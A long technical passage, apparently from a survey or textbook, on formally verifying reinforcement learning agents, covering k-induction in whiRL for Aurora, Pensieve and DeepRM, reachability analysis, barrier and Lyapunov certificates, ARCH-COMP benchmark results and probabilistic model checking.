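The method of $k$-induction adds a second check, which ignores where the run started. The verifier looks for $k$ consecutive good states followed by a bad one. If no such sequence exists, and the first $k$ states of every run are also good, then no run can reach a bad state, because its first bad state would have to follow $k$ good ones, which the second check has ruled out.

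For the counter, this check fails with $k = 1$, because 5 is harmless and leads to 7. It also fails with $k = 2$ (3, 5, 7) and $k = 3$ (1, 3, 5, 7). The counter never visits any of these odd numbers, but the check does not use that fact. With $k = 4$, the sequence would have to begin at −1, which is not a state, so the check succeeds and the property holds forever.

Later in 2021, Amir and colleagues published whiRL 2.0, which uses $k$-induction and extends it to liveness properties. The verifier looks for a run of $k$ consecutive states, starting anywhere, with no good state among them. If there is no such run, every $k$ consecutive states include a good one, however long the agent operates. Unlike bounded model checking, this search also accepts runs that don't form a loop, so finding none is a stronger result. If the search does find a run, the question stays open, since the next state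 might be good.

The two methods work well together. In Amir and colleagues' slides, whiRL 2.0 starts at $k = 1$ and tries both to find a violation and to prove that none exists. If both attempts fail, it raises $k$ by one and tries again.

An invariant can give a more direct proof. It is a condition that every initial state satisfies and every transition preserves, so it holds throughout every run. "The number is even" is an invariant of the counter because zero is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Since 7 is odd, the counter can never reach it. The verifier has to check only one step at a time, but someone has to think of the invariant first, and no algorithm can find a useful one in every case.

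whiRL 2.0 partly automates this search for agents like Aurora. Aurora sometimes cuts its rate on an excellent network, so the user can ask for the largest cut that is possible there. The tool narrows down the answer by the same repeated halving that exposed the different rules in copies of Aurora, and within seconds it gives a size that the cuts never reach. That bound covers every excellent history, so it applies at every step of every run.

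### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues chose agents for computer systems because specialists had already reduced the agents' inputs to a few meaningful numbers, so the networks can be small. Aurora has 48 neurons and Pensieve has 384. DeepRM, which decides when to start jobs on a shared group of computers, has 20.

Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM all needed changes before whiRL could check them. The researchers replaced Aurora's hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs. Pensieve and DeepRM originally gave a probability for each action, so the researchers trained versions that always take the action with the highest score. Pensieve's inputs also include the download time and download speed of each piece of video. These are related by a multiplication, which Marabou cannot express, so the researchers fixed one of them in each query. They stress that a violation in one of these versions does not show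 that the original system would misbehave. Some of the systems also have hand-written rules that override the network.

The table gives their verdicts. "Heavy loss" means at least half the packets are lost while delays stay close to their minimum, as on a link with a short queue.

| Agent | Required behaviour | $k$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent network: eventually change the rate | Up to 10 | No violation found |
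| Aurora | Excellent network: eventually raise the rate | 2 | Violated |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | 1 | Violated |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | Up to 8 | No violation found; no answer for 9 or 10 |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: eventually leave the lowest resolution | 2 to 8 | Violated at every length |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually stop choosing higher resolutions | 2 to 8 | No violation found |
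| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs waiting: start one | 1 | Proved |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job waiting: start it | 1 | Violated |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five small jobs waiting: wait | 1 | Violated |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five large jobs waiting: wait | 1 | Violated |

The counterexample in which Aurora fails to raise its rate is the loop that ends at the minimum rate. The transition relation is very permissive, but this counterexample is still believable because a sender that keeps slowing down would probably keep seeing excellent conditions. Aurora also failed to slow down immediately after a history of high but fluctuating losses. Its neural network's output was zero, so the rate stayed the same.

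Three of Aurora's four properties took seconds to check. The fourth, which requires Aurora to eventually lower the rate, took seconds for $k$ up to 3, minutes for $k$ from 4 to 6, and hours for $k = 7$ and $k = 8$. For $k = 9$ and $k = 10$, the solver reached the 24-hour limit without an answer. These runs used a single thread of an ordinary processor.

Pensieve downloads video in four-second pieces. For every length from three to nine pieces (12 to 36 seconds), whiRL found a video in which Pensieve chose the lowest resolution for every piece after the first. Each piece arrived faster than it took to play, so a higher resolution was possible. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward caused this, because it heavily penalises pauses in playback. The penalty would also explain why they found no video in which Pensieve kept choosing higher resolutions on a slow connection.

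The Pensieve queries took from a few seconds to about an hour. At $k = 8$ they involved eight copies of a 384-neuron network, or 3,072 neurons in all, yet they finished sooner than Aurora's queries with 384 neurons. The number of neurons is a poor guide to running time. Pensieve's runs began with only one piece downloaded and the rest of its history set to zero, which left the solver far fewer possibilities to check than Aurora's unrestricted starting states.

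DeepRM managed 10 units of processing and 10 of memory. A small job needed one unit of each for one step, and a large job needed all 10 units of each for 20 steps. Each property took a few seconds to check.

The paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM property whiRL proved. It gives the number of the property about five small jobs but describes the one about a single large job. Later work by Amir and colleagues shows that the number is right and the description is wrong. They list the small-job property as proved and also proved a more general result that implies it. That result applies only when the queue is full, so it does not cover a single large job. The violation listed for the large-job property therefore depends on the numbering in the first paper.

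The general result also explains DeepRM's other failures. Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue holds five identical jobs, either all small or all large, DeepRM always gives a higher score to starting job 2 than to waiting, whatever share of resources is in use. It therefore never waits with such a queue, even when no resources are free. The counterexamples that whiRL had found were typical of DeepRM's behaviour, and the one property that DeepRM satisfied was a side effect of the same bias.

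### Properties as acceptance tests

Software companies often require a program to pass acceptance tests before they release it. Eliyahu and colleagues proposed using properties in the same way to decide when an agent has trained for long enough. They tried this with Aurora, which trained for seven episodes, and Pensieve, which trained for ten.

According to whiRL, after the first training episode Aurora satisfied the requirements to eventually change its rate and to eventually lower it, but it never satisfied the other two during training. Pensieve also did all its learning early. The researchers think the rewards penalise certain situations so heavily that the agent quickly learns to handle them, but penalise other faults too lightly for it to correct them.

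In these two cases, the tests did not help choose a stopping point. Waiting for Aurora to pass all four would have meant training well beyond the planned seven episodes, with no sign of progress. A property that fails throughout training is better evidence that the reward needs changing, or that the system needs a hand-written rule for that situation.

### Conflicting verdicts on Aurora

With whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues reported proofs of two liveness properties for Aurora, though both proofs are now in doubt, at least as the paper states them. The proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent network took a few seconds with $k = 2$. The proof that it eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss took about 4.5 hours with $k = 5$.

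The proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate must concern a different network or a different property from those in the first whiRL study, which found a two-state loop in which the rate never rises. An agent can repeat such a loop for any number of steps, so a $k$-induction check of the same property on the same network would fail at every $k$.

The evidence points to the property. Amir and colleagues say that they used the properties from the first study and that whiRL had been unable to verify these two. But whiRL had found a violation of the requirement to raise the rate. On an excellent network, the requirement it had left unresolved was the weaker one, to change the rate eventually in either direction. Amir and colleagues' slides list the two requirements separately, with the numbers they had in the first study.

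Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, independently tested the same four properties with their own tool, Reinfier. They proved that Aurora eventually changes its rate, but found that it can violate the requirement to raise it. They also list whiRL's result for raising the rate as "falsified". whiRL 2.0 therefore almost certainly proved that Aurora eventually changes its rate. The text and appendix of the whiRL 2.0 paper both give the condition as a positive output, and so appear to describe the wrong property.

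The remaining, much weaker guarantee is that the agent's output is nonzero for at least one of any two consecutive decisions on an excellent network. A cut in the rate satisfies this, and so does a rise too small to notice. The loop down to the minimum rate also satisfies it, because the agent's output stays negative throughout. Yang and colleagues also found that the guarantee no longer holds if the readings can stray a little further from perfect, with latency ratios up to 1.11 and sending ratios up to 1.17.

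The 4.5-hour proof has a more serious problem, because Yang and colleagues found that Aurora does not always eventually lower its rate under heavy loss. They report that the whiRL team confirmed a mistake in its papers, and they attribute the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the property. If both versions of whiRL used that encoding, the mistake also affects the earlier result of no violation up to $k = 8$.

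Yang and colleagues' own result is not conclusive either. They let the sending ratios vary between a lower limit and 100, and searched for the lowest limit at which each requirement holds. They found 50.11 both for lowering the rate eventually and for lowering it at once. A single bad decision breaks the requirement to act at once, but Aurora must fail at every step of a loop to break the other. A loop would normally require more extreme readings, so the identical limits suggest that the tool may have counted a single bad decision as a permanent failure. Unless someone publishes a full loop or a corrected proof, the property is best treated as undecided.

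The limit of 50.11 may also be a result of stopping the search at 100, rather than evidence that Aurora reacts reliably only when about 98 per cent of its packets go missing. 100 is almost exactly twice 50.11, and some of the copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues trained failed only when the highest ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. A network with that rule would produce a limit near 50 in any search that stops at 100, however severe the losses.

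### Later tools and larger problems

Users can easily misstate a property when they have to write each condition as instructions to a particular solver. Yang and colleagues designed a concise language for Reinfier in which the user lists the assumptions about the inputs and then the required outputs. Reinfier translates the list, makes the copies of the network and can send the same query to several verifiers, which helps to catch errors in any one of them. Comparing their results would not catch a property the user had stated wrongly, because every verifier would receive the same mistake.

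Reinfier can also search for the point at which a verdict changes, much as whiRL 2.0 does, and it can vary any number in the property to do so. For Aurora under heavy loss, it proved that the output always stays below 86, but outputs close to that limit do occur. By Aurora's update rule, an output of 85 would more than triple the sending rate in one step, when at least half the packets are already being lost.

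The methods also have limits that faster computers would not remove. whiRL handles only agents that always respond to the same input in the same way, and the user has to supply the transition relation. Yang and colleagues say that Reinfier, like earlier tools, cannot directly handle randomness or an unknown environment in properties that span several steps. An over-approximation can represent random events, but it causes more false alarms.

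A proof may also cover less than its description suggests. Amir and colleagues proved in about 20 minutes, with $k = 1$, that Pensieve behaves properly on a slow connection. They assumed that the last eight pieces had all taken equally long to download, and checked 111 download times, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The proof does not cover the times in between or a connection whose speed varies. They also checked a weaker condition than the one in the first study. Pensieve only had to avoid the highest of its six resolutions, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues had counted every resolution above the lowest as a failure.

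Agents that control vehicles or robots are even harder to verify, because their environments follow nonlinear equations of motion that the solver has to include at every step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) say that solvers that split a problem into cases cannot handle large networks, while those that pass limits forward from one step to the next are faster but lose too much precision.

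A solver loses precision when it does not track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose that a vehicle is at most 1 metre to either side of its lane's centre, and that its controller moves it halfway back at each step. After one step it is within 0.5 metres of the centre. A solver that tracks only separate limits for the position and the correction adds a position between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the solver calculates that the vehicle could be 58 metres from the centre, although it is within a millimetre.

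Akinwande and colleagues track these dependencies across time steps. Their program RAIL encloses the curved equations in flat-sided shapes, which a verifier can process together with the network. A second program, CLIPPER, uses branch and bound on the whole system. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER can tighten the shapes, split neurons into cases, or do both. The researchers report significant improvements over earlier tools, but say that the best solvers still cannot handle the network sizes and equations of motion that autonomous vehicles and robots require.

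The proofs and searches for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM covered at most ten steps and networks of 20 to 384 neurons. The 24-hour timeouts date from 2021, and whiRL can use any verifier that accepts its queries, so a modern one on a graphics processor would probably get further with Aurora. Progress in verifying single decisions does not carry over directly to sequences. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier for reinforcement learning also has to account for how decisions depend on earlier ones, how the agent and its environment affect each other, and how conditions in use may differ from those the designers expected.

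## Proving safety for agents that control physical systems

The proofs about Aurora had to allow for almost any response from the Internet. Cars, aircraft and robots are more predictable, because equations of motion give the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A verifier can use these equations to rule out most of the runs that a model as loose as Aurora's would allow. It must also check what happens between decisions, because a vehicle can hit something at any moment.

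### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis works out where the closed loop can go from a whole set of starting states at once. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in now.
2. Bound the actions that the policy could choose in those states, as for a single decision.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that those actions could lead to by the next decision, and the states in between.
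4. Check whether any of these states are unsafe. If none are, start again from the new set.

Take a car that is driving straight towards a wall, with a gap of $d$ metres and a speed of $v$ metres per second. Once a second the policy chooses a deceleration $a$ and holds it until the next decision. After one second,

$$v' = v - a, \qquad d' = d - v + \tfrac{1}{2}a.$$

Suppose the network has learned to set $a = v/2$. Each second, the car then covers $0.75v$ metres and its speed halves. The car starts 20 to 21 metres from the wall, at 10 to 12 metres per second. Even from 12 metres per second, it needs only $9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + \dots = 18$ metres to stop, so it never reaches the wall.

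The simplest verifier stores each set as a box, with a separate range for each variable. It finds that the deceleration in the first second lies between 5 and 6. It then calculates the lowest possible speed by subtracting the hardest braking from the lowest starting speed, $10 - 6 = 4$, although the policy brakes that hard only at 12 metres per second. The table compares the true ranges with the boxes.

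| Time | True gap (m) | Gap in the box (m) | True speed (m/s) | Speed in the box (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 to 21 | 20 to 21 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 s | 11 to 13.5 | 10.5 to 14 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| 2 s | 6.5 to 9.75 | 4.5 to 11.75 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 3 s | 4.25 to 7.88 | −0.38 to 12.5 | 1.25 to 1.5 | −2 to 4.75 |

Each second, the true range of speeds halves, while the range in the box grows by half. After three seconds the box includes negative gaps, so the verifier raises a false alarm about a crash.

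Boxes lose precision even if the verifier tracks how the braking depends on the speed, because a box has to line up with the axes and the true set may be tilted. Suppose a square set turns by 45 degrees at each step, much as the state of a swinging pendulum rotates when its position and speed are plotted against each other. The smallest box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier boxes the set again after every turn, the box is 16 times as wide after eight turns, even though the true square is back where it began.

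One remedy is to split the starting set. If the verifier treats starting speeds below and above 11 metres per second separately, the gap stays above 1.9 metres for three seconds even with the simple boxes, but the false alarm returns in the fourth second. Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of variables grows, just as it does for a network with many inputs.

The leading tools use shapes that record how the variables depend on one another. A Taylor model, for example, consists of a polynomial in the starting values and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For the car, the polynomial is exact. The gap after three seconds is $d_0 - 1.3125\,v_0$, where $d_0$ and $v_0$ are the starting values, so it is at least $20 - 15.75 = 4.25$ metres.

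A real network and real physics would leave some error in the interval. Suppose each decision adds an error of up to 0.1 metres per second to the speed. If the verifier bounds this error as loosely as the boxes bounded the speed, the existing error grows by half every second, another 0.1 is added, and the total reaches about 11 metres per second after ten seconds. Tools can slow this growth, but errors still tend to build up as Taylor models and similar shapes pass through many decisions.

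### Unlimited time

A reachability calculation covers only a finite time, however long it runs. Proving that a system is safe forever requires an invariant, which here means a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones. Each state in the set leads only to states in the set, so the system never leaves it.

For the car, take all the states in which the speed is not negative and the gap is at least 1.5 times the speed. The starting states belong to this set because $1.5 \times 12 = 18$, which is less than 20. After one second the new gap satisfies

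$$d' = d - 0.75v \ \ge\ 1.5v - 0.75v = 0.75v = 1.5v',$$

so the car is still in the set. The gap is never negative there, and within each second it only shrinks, so its value at the end of the second is the smallest. The car therefore never hits the wall, and the proof needed only one step.

Over-approximation can hide such a set. Speeds between 0 and 12 actually lead to speeds between 0 and 6, which lie inside the original range, but the simple boxes would give −6 to 12, which extends below that range.

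No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system will ever reach an unsafe state. This is well known for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches such as a change of gear. The usual proof relies on the two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores two whole numbers. Each line of its program adds one to a number, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a number is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If a physical system can imitate the machine, an algorithm that could decide which states the system reaches could also decide whether the program stops. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) points out that this rules out a general method even for systems that follow hand-written rules.

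*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for ReLU networks with just three inputs and three outputs, even when the physics is trivial. Three numbers can describe the state of a two-counter machine (its two counters and the current line of its program). If the environment only returns the network's outputs as its next inputs, the network can run the program one line at a time.

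The argument depends on runs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out proofs over a fixed time, or proofs for particular systems such as the car. In practice, reachability tools limit the time they cover, over-approximate the set of reachable states, and sometimes return "unknown".

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate function turns the search for a suitable set into a search for a formula. A barrier function $B$ gives every state a number, and the states where the number is zero or more form the set that the system never leaves. With $x'$ for the state that follows $x$ under the policy, the conditions are:

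- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state;
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state;
- if $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(x') \ge 0$.

For the car, $B = d - 1.5v$ satisfies all three. It equals the car's final stopping distance from the wall, so it stays constant throughout a run. Its lowest value over the starting states is 2 metres.

If the policy reacts continuously and the state changes at the rate $f(x, \pi(x))$, a common form of the third condition is

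$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ \ge\ -\alpha B(x)$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes along a run. The condition lets $B$ fall quickly when it is large but forces the fall to slow as $B$ approaches zero, so $B$ never becomes negative.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target state $x^*$. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

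$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x') < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*.$$

If $V$ and the closed loop are continuous and the states stay within a bounded region, the system approaches the target. The square of the car's speed is a Lyapunov function for the speed alone, since it falls to a quarter every second. This proves that the car slows towards a standstill, but not that it avoids the wall. A car that starts 15 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second has the same Lyapunov function but still hits it.

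A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove safety too. Because $V$ only decreases, a system that starts in the set of states with $V(x) \le c$ stays in that set, for any constant $c$. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, then $c - V$ is a barrier function.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

People can find certificates by hand for simple systems, but rarely for a policy with hundreds of neurons. A second neural network can learn one instead. The designers sample many states and train the network to reduce a penalty for broken conditions, such as

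$$\sum_{\text{starting } x} \max(0, -B(x)) \;+ \sum_{\text{unsafe } x} \max(0, B(x) + \epsilon) \;+ \sum_{B(x) \ge 0} \max(0, -B(x')),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive margin. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold for every state in the sample, but they may fail elsewhere.

Suppose training for the car produces $B = d - 1.4v$ instead of $d - 1.5v$. This function classifies a car 14 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second as safe, although it needs 15 metres to stop. The third condition fails only when the gap is between 1.4 and 1.45 times the speed. If the sampled range covers gaps up to 50 metres and speeds up to 12 metres per second, those states make up 0.6 per cent of the range. A random sample of a hundred states would include none of them about 55 per cent of the time.

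A verifier must therefore search for any state with $B(x) \ge 0$ and $B(x') < 0$. The query contains the policy, the equations of motion and two copies of the certificate, one for $x$ and one for $x'$. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it. In the 2026 verification competition, few tools could answer all the queries about safety certificates.

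### Reachability results in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. The organisers run the tools on the same computer but do not rank them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) gives results from five tools on 12 tasks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) covers four of those tools on the same tasks, with almost the same verdicts.

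Many of the tasks set a time limit as well as a safe region. In one, a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe Signal Temporal Logic, a language for such requirements that also measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks them, in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

The table gives the time in seconds that three tools needed for a proof in 2026.

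| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | 5 s, 50 decisions | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Drive to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 decisions | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Turn a rigid body without entering an unsafe state | 6 | 192 | 3 s, 30 decisions | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Fly a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 decisions | 33 | 3,466 | No proof |
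| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 decisions | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| The same, trained on sets of states | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 decisions | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 decisions | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for the docking and obstacle tasks. Most of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing one.

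The proofs also cover only small sets of starting states. In the driving task, the car's starting position lies in a square five centimetres wide. Covering a ten-by-ten-metre area would take 40,000 such squares, or more than three days at JuliaReach's speed. The starting direction and speed would still be confined to narrow ranges.

The quadrotor shows how much the size of the starting set matters. Its position and velocity could each start up to 0.4 units from zero in every direction. CROWN-Reach split this set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not prove the property from the full set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded when the researchers made each of the six ranges a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

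No tool has yet proved that the docking spacecraft stays within its speed limit for the full range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit itself, which rises with the distance from the other spacecraft and so forms a curved boundary. The starting conditions also leave little room for error. At the nearest permitted starting point, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396, so an over-approximation that adds 0.008 metres per second would immediately raise a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the property after the researchers halved the range of starting speeds.

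Balancing a pole on a cart is hard to verify for a different reason. The controller acts 50 times a second, so a proof covering ten seconds has to pass through the network 500 times. CORA completed one in 227 seconds, but only for a smaller set of starting states, with each range cut to 40 per cent of its original width and the volume to about 2.6 per cent. None of the other tools reported a proof.

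The two obstacle controllers have the same architecture, but one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which encouraged it to give similar actions in similar states. CORA proved this controller safe about 180 times faster than it did the one with ordinary training. Policies that behave safely can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to prove safe, and designers can influence that difficulty during training.

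The tools also found real faults. The controller of a simulated aircraft with 12 state variables broke its limits within 0.7 seconds when started from one corner of the starting set, and the tools that reported on it confirmed the violation in two to seven seconds. JuliaReach confirmed it by enclosing a simulated run in a computed set, which rules out rounding error in the simulation as the cause of the apparent failure.

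Another task covers a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system chooses among nine small networks based on its previous advice. The original property has to hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose over ten seconds. The tools checked only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer. In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved three of the resulting eight cases and found violations in the other five. The three proofs do not cover a pilot who mixes these choices.

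A small change in the model can reverse a verification result. In 2026, three tools proved the pendulum property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. In both years, immrax's results table for the rigid-body task records a violation while the accompanying text reports a proof, so one of them must be wrong.

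### A robot that steers by its sensors

The ARCH-COMP controllers receive a few exact numbers, such as position and speed, whereas a mobile robot relies on sensor readings. Computing the robot's possible future states would require equations for how every reading changes as it moves past obstacles. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the set of possible actions instead.

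The robot had to cross an arena ten metres square with eight obstacles. Its policy had 26 inputs, including 20 distance readings, and the researchers kept the hidden layers to 26 neurons each so that they could analyse the policy. The training method, VIA, penalises the robot for every step it spends too close to an obstacle and limits the average penalty over the worst tenth of episodes.

After training, the researchers took each state from recorded runs and let every input vary by up to 0.01. They used Taylor models to bound the robot's forward speed and turning rate, which took about 2.5 seconds per state. They then simulated the robot's motion until its next decision for nine combinations of speed and turning rate within those bounds, and rated the state safe if none led to a collision.

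VIA reached the goal in 98.3 per cent of simulated runs, and 99.1 per cent of its states passed the check. A method called RCPO had a lower average cost, 1.17 against 1.52, but only 97.4 per cent of its states passed. He et al. conclude that the check reveals risks that the average cost does not show.

However, the check predicted collisions poorly. TD3, an ordinary method without safety constraints, collided in 15 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for RCPO, yet more of TD3's states passed the check (98.4 per cent). When the researchers ran VIA's policy on a physical robot, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8 per cent of runs, while the share of states that passed barely changed. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4 per cent of VIA's states passed. The check covers only the time up to the next decision, so a robot can pass it repeatedly while driving towards an obstacle.

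He and colleagues say that they prove only the bounds on the actions and that the collision check does not prove closed-loop safety. The nine combinations are also only a sample of the possible actions, so the check could miss an action between them that leads to a collision.

### Learned equations of motion

Some systems, such as a robot arm pushing a block across a table, are too complicated to model with equations worked out by hand. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recorded movements to predict the block's next state. A reachability tool then has to bound the outputs of two networks, one for the policy and one for the physics.

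Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, built DiffReach, a tool for proving that such agents are safe. At each decision, it bounds the policy's action by a linear function of the state plus an interval. It then holds the action fixed and moves the state forward in small time steps with Taylor models. DiffReach keeps the linear dependencies between variables throughout, whereas some earlier tools lost them by turning the Taylor model into a box before analysing the network.

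DiffReach runs its calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. For six drones linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables, it computed reachable sets over 100 time steps (two simulated seconds) in 0.2 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed an hour for one quadrotor, but the tasks are not comparable, because the drones' starting positions and velocities varied by only 0.05 and DiffReach did not have to prove a property. DiffReach's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling misses some extreme states, so the true ratio is probably lower.

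Results were worse for longer runs. In tests of a neural controller for one quadrotor, the computed set typically had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set over the original period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. The second figure excludes the 42 per cent of longer runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the range of the quadrotor's tilt and heading into eight pieces reduced that share to 24 per cent and the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2.

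Because DiffReach is fast, the researchers could use it during training as well as afterwards. They added a penalty for wide reachable sets, which made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly. They also used it to plan the movements of a real robot arm as it pushed a T-shaped block, checking each plan's reachable sets and making about ten new plans a second. The guarantees apply to the learned model of the block, which may not match how the real block behaves.

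### Reachable sets or certificates

Reachability analysis needs a set of starting states, a time limit and equations for the closed loop, but it doesn't require anyone to guess why the system is safe. It suits short manoeuvres from known conditions, such as a landing or an emergency stop, and it can also prove that a system reaches its goal by a deadline. It works less well over long periods. The longest period in the 12 ARCH-COMP tasks is 40 seconds, and that task is still unproved.

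A certificate also needs the equations, but a verifier checks it one step at a time, so errors do not build up and the proof holds for unlimited time. This suits systems that run continuously, such as a drone that has to stay upright, but the check has to cover every state in the certificate's set. A reachability tool can handle 12 variables if they all start within narrow ranges, whereas a certificate often has to hold over wide ranges.

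A failed reachability check gives more information about the policy than a failed certificate. When a reachability tool finds a possible crash, the engineer can simulate runs from that part of the starting set to see whether the crash is real. For the braking car, the certificate $B = d - 2v$ fails because it is negative at 20 metres and 12 metres per second, although a car in that state stops safely. The engineer then has to decide whether to look for a better function or a better policy.

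A proof can also combine reachability analysis with a certificate. Suppose the car's certificate is valid only at speeds up to 3 metres per second. Reachability analysis can cover the first two seconds, after which the car's speed must be between 2.5 and 3 metres per second. If the certificate accepts all the states the car can be in at that point, it covers the rest of the run.

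## Measuring how likely or how widespread a violation is

A yes-or-no test of whether an agent can fail may not distinguish good agents from bad ones. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) studied agents that use a piston to keep a ball bouncing. From some starting positions the piston cannot reach the ball, so every policy fails there. Similarly, if a motor sometimes misfires, a long enough run of faults can make any controller fail, however well designed.

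A single counterexample doesn't show how large a problem is. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks that fail verification of the same property. One violates it only in a small area around the counterexample, while the other violates it in many places.

An engineer can instead compute the probability that a run reaches a bad state, which requires a model of the environment. Another option is to measure the share of inputs for which the policy breaks a property, which requires only the network.

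### The Markov chain of a fixed policy

After training, the policy no longer changes, so the agent and its environment together form a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses $a$. Then the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

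$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s,a,s').$$

Suppose a car is steady, drifting or crashed. A steady car starts to drift with probability 0.1 at each step. When the car drifts, the policy steers back with probability 0.8, which always works. Otherwise it does nothing, and the car then crashes half the time and keeps drifting half the time. The formula gives these probabilities:

| From | To steady | To drifting | To crashed |
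|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drifting | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of a crash within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if the car has already crashed, and 0 for the other two states when $k = 0$. Otherwise,

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s').$$

A drifting car crashes within one step with probability 0.1 and within two with probability 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. A steady car crashes within one step with probability 0, within two with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and within three with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. Within 100 steps, the steady car's crash probability rises to about 0.63.

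With no time limit, the probability of a crash is 1, because the car keeps drifting and each drift might end in a crash. The probability would still be 1 if the policy failed to steer back only once in a million times, but the average time before a crash would then be about 22 million steps instead of 100. A probability over unlimited time can therefore be as uninformative as a yes-or-no verdict.

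### Exact probabilities with Storm

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built such chains for agents that choose their actions at random. Their program runs the policy's network in the initial state and records every action with a probability above zero and every state that could follow. It then does the same for each new state. Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance, then computes the probability of the event in question.

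The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. However, the environment must have a finite number of states and actions, and the policy must not use memory of earlier states. The researchers tested it on simplified versions of two video games and on a grid world with moving obstacles. For comparison, they built the smaller chain in which the agent always takes its most likely action.

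| Task and event | Most likely action only: states | Probability | Time | Actual random policy: states | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 s | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever hit an object | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

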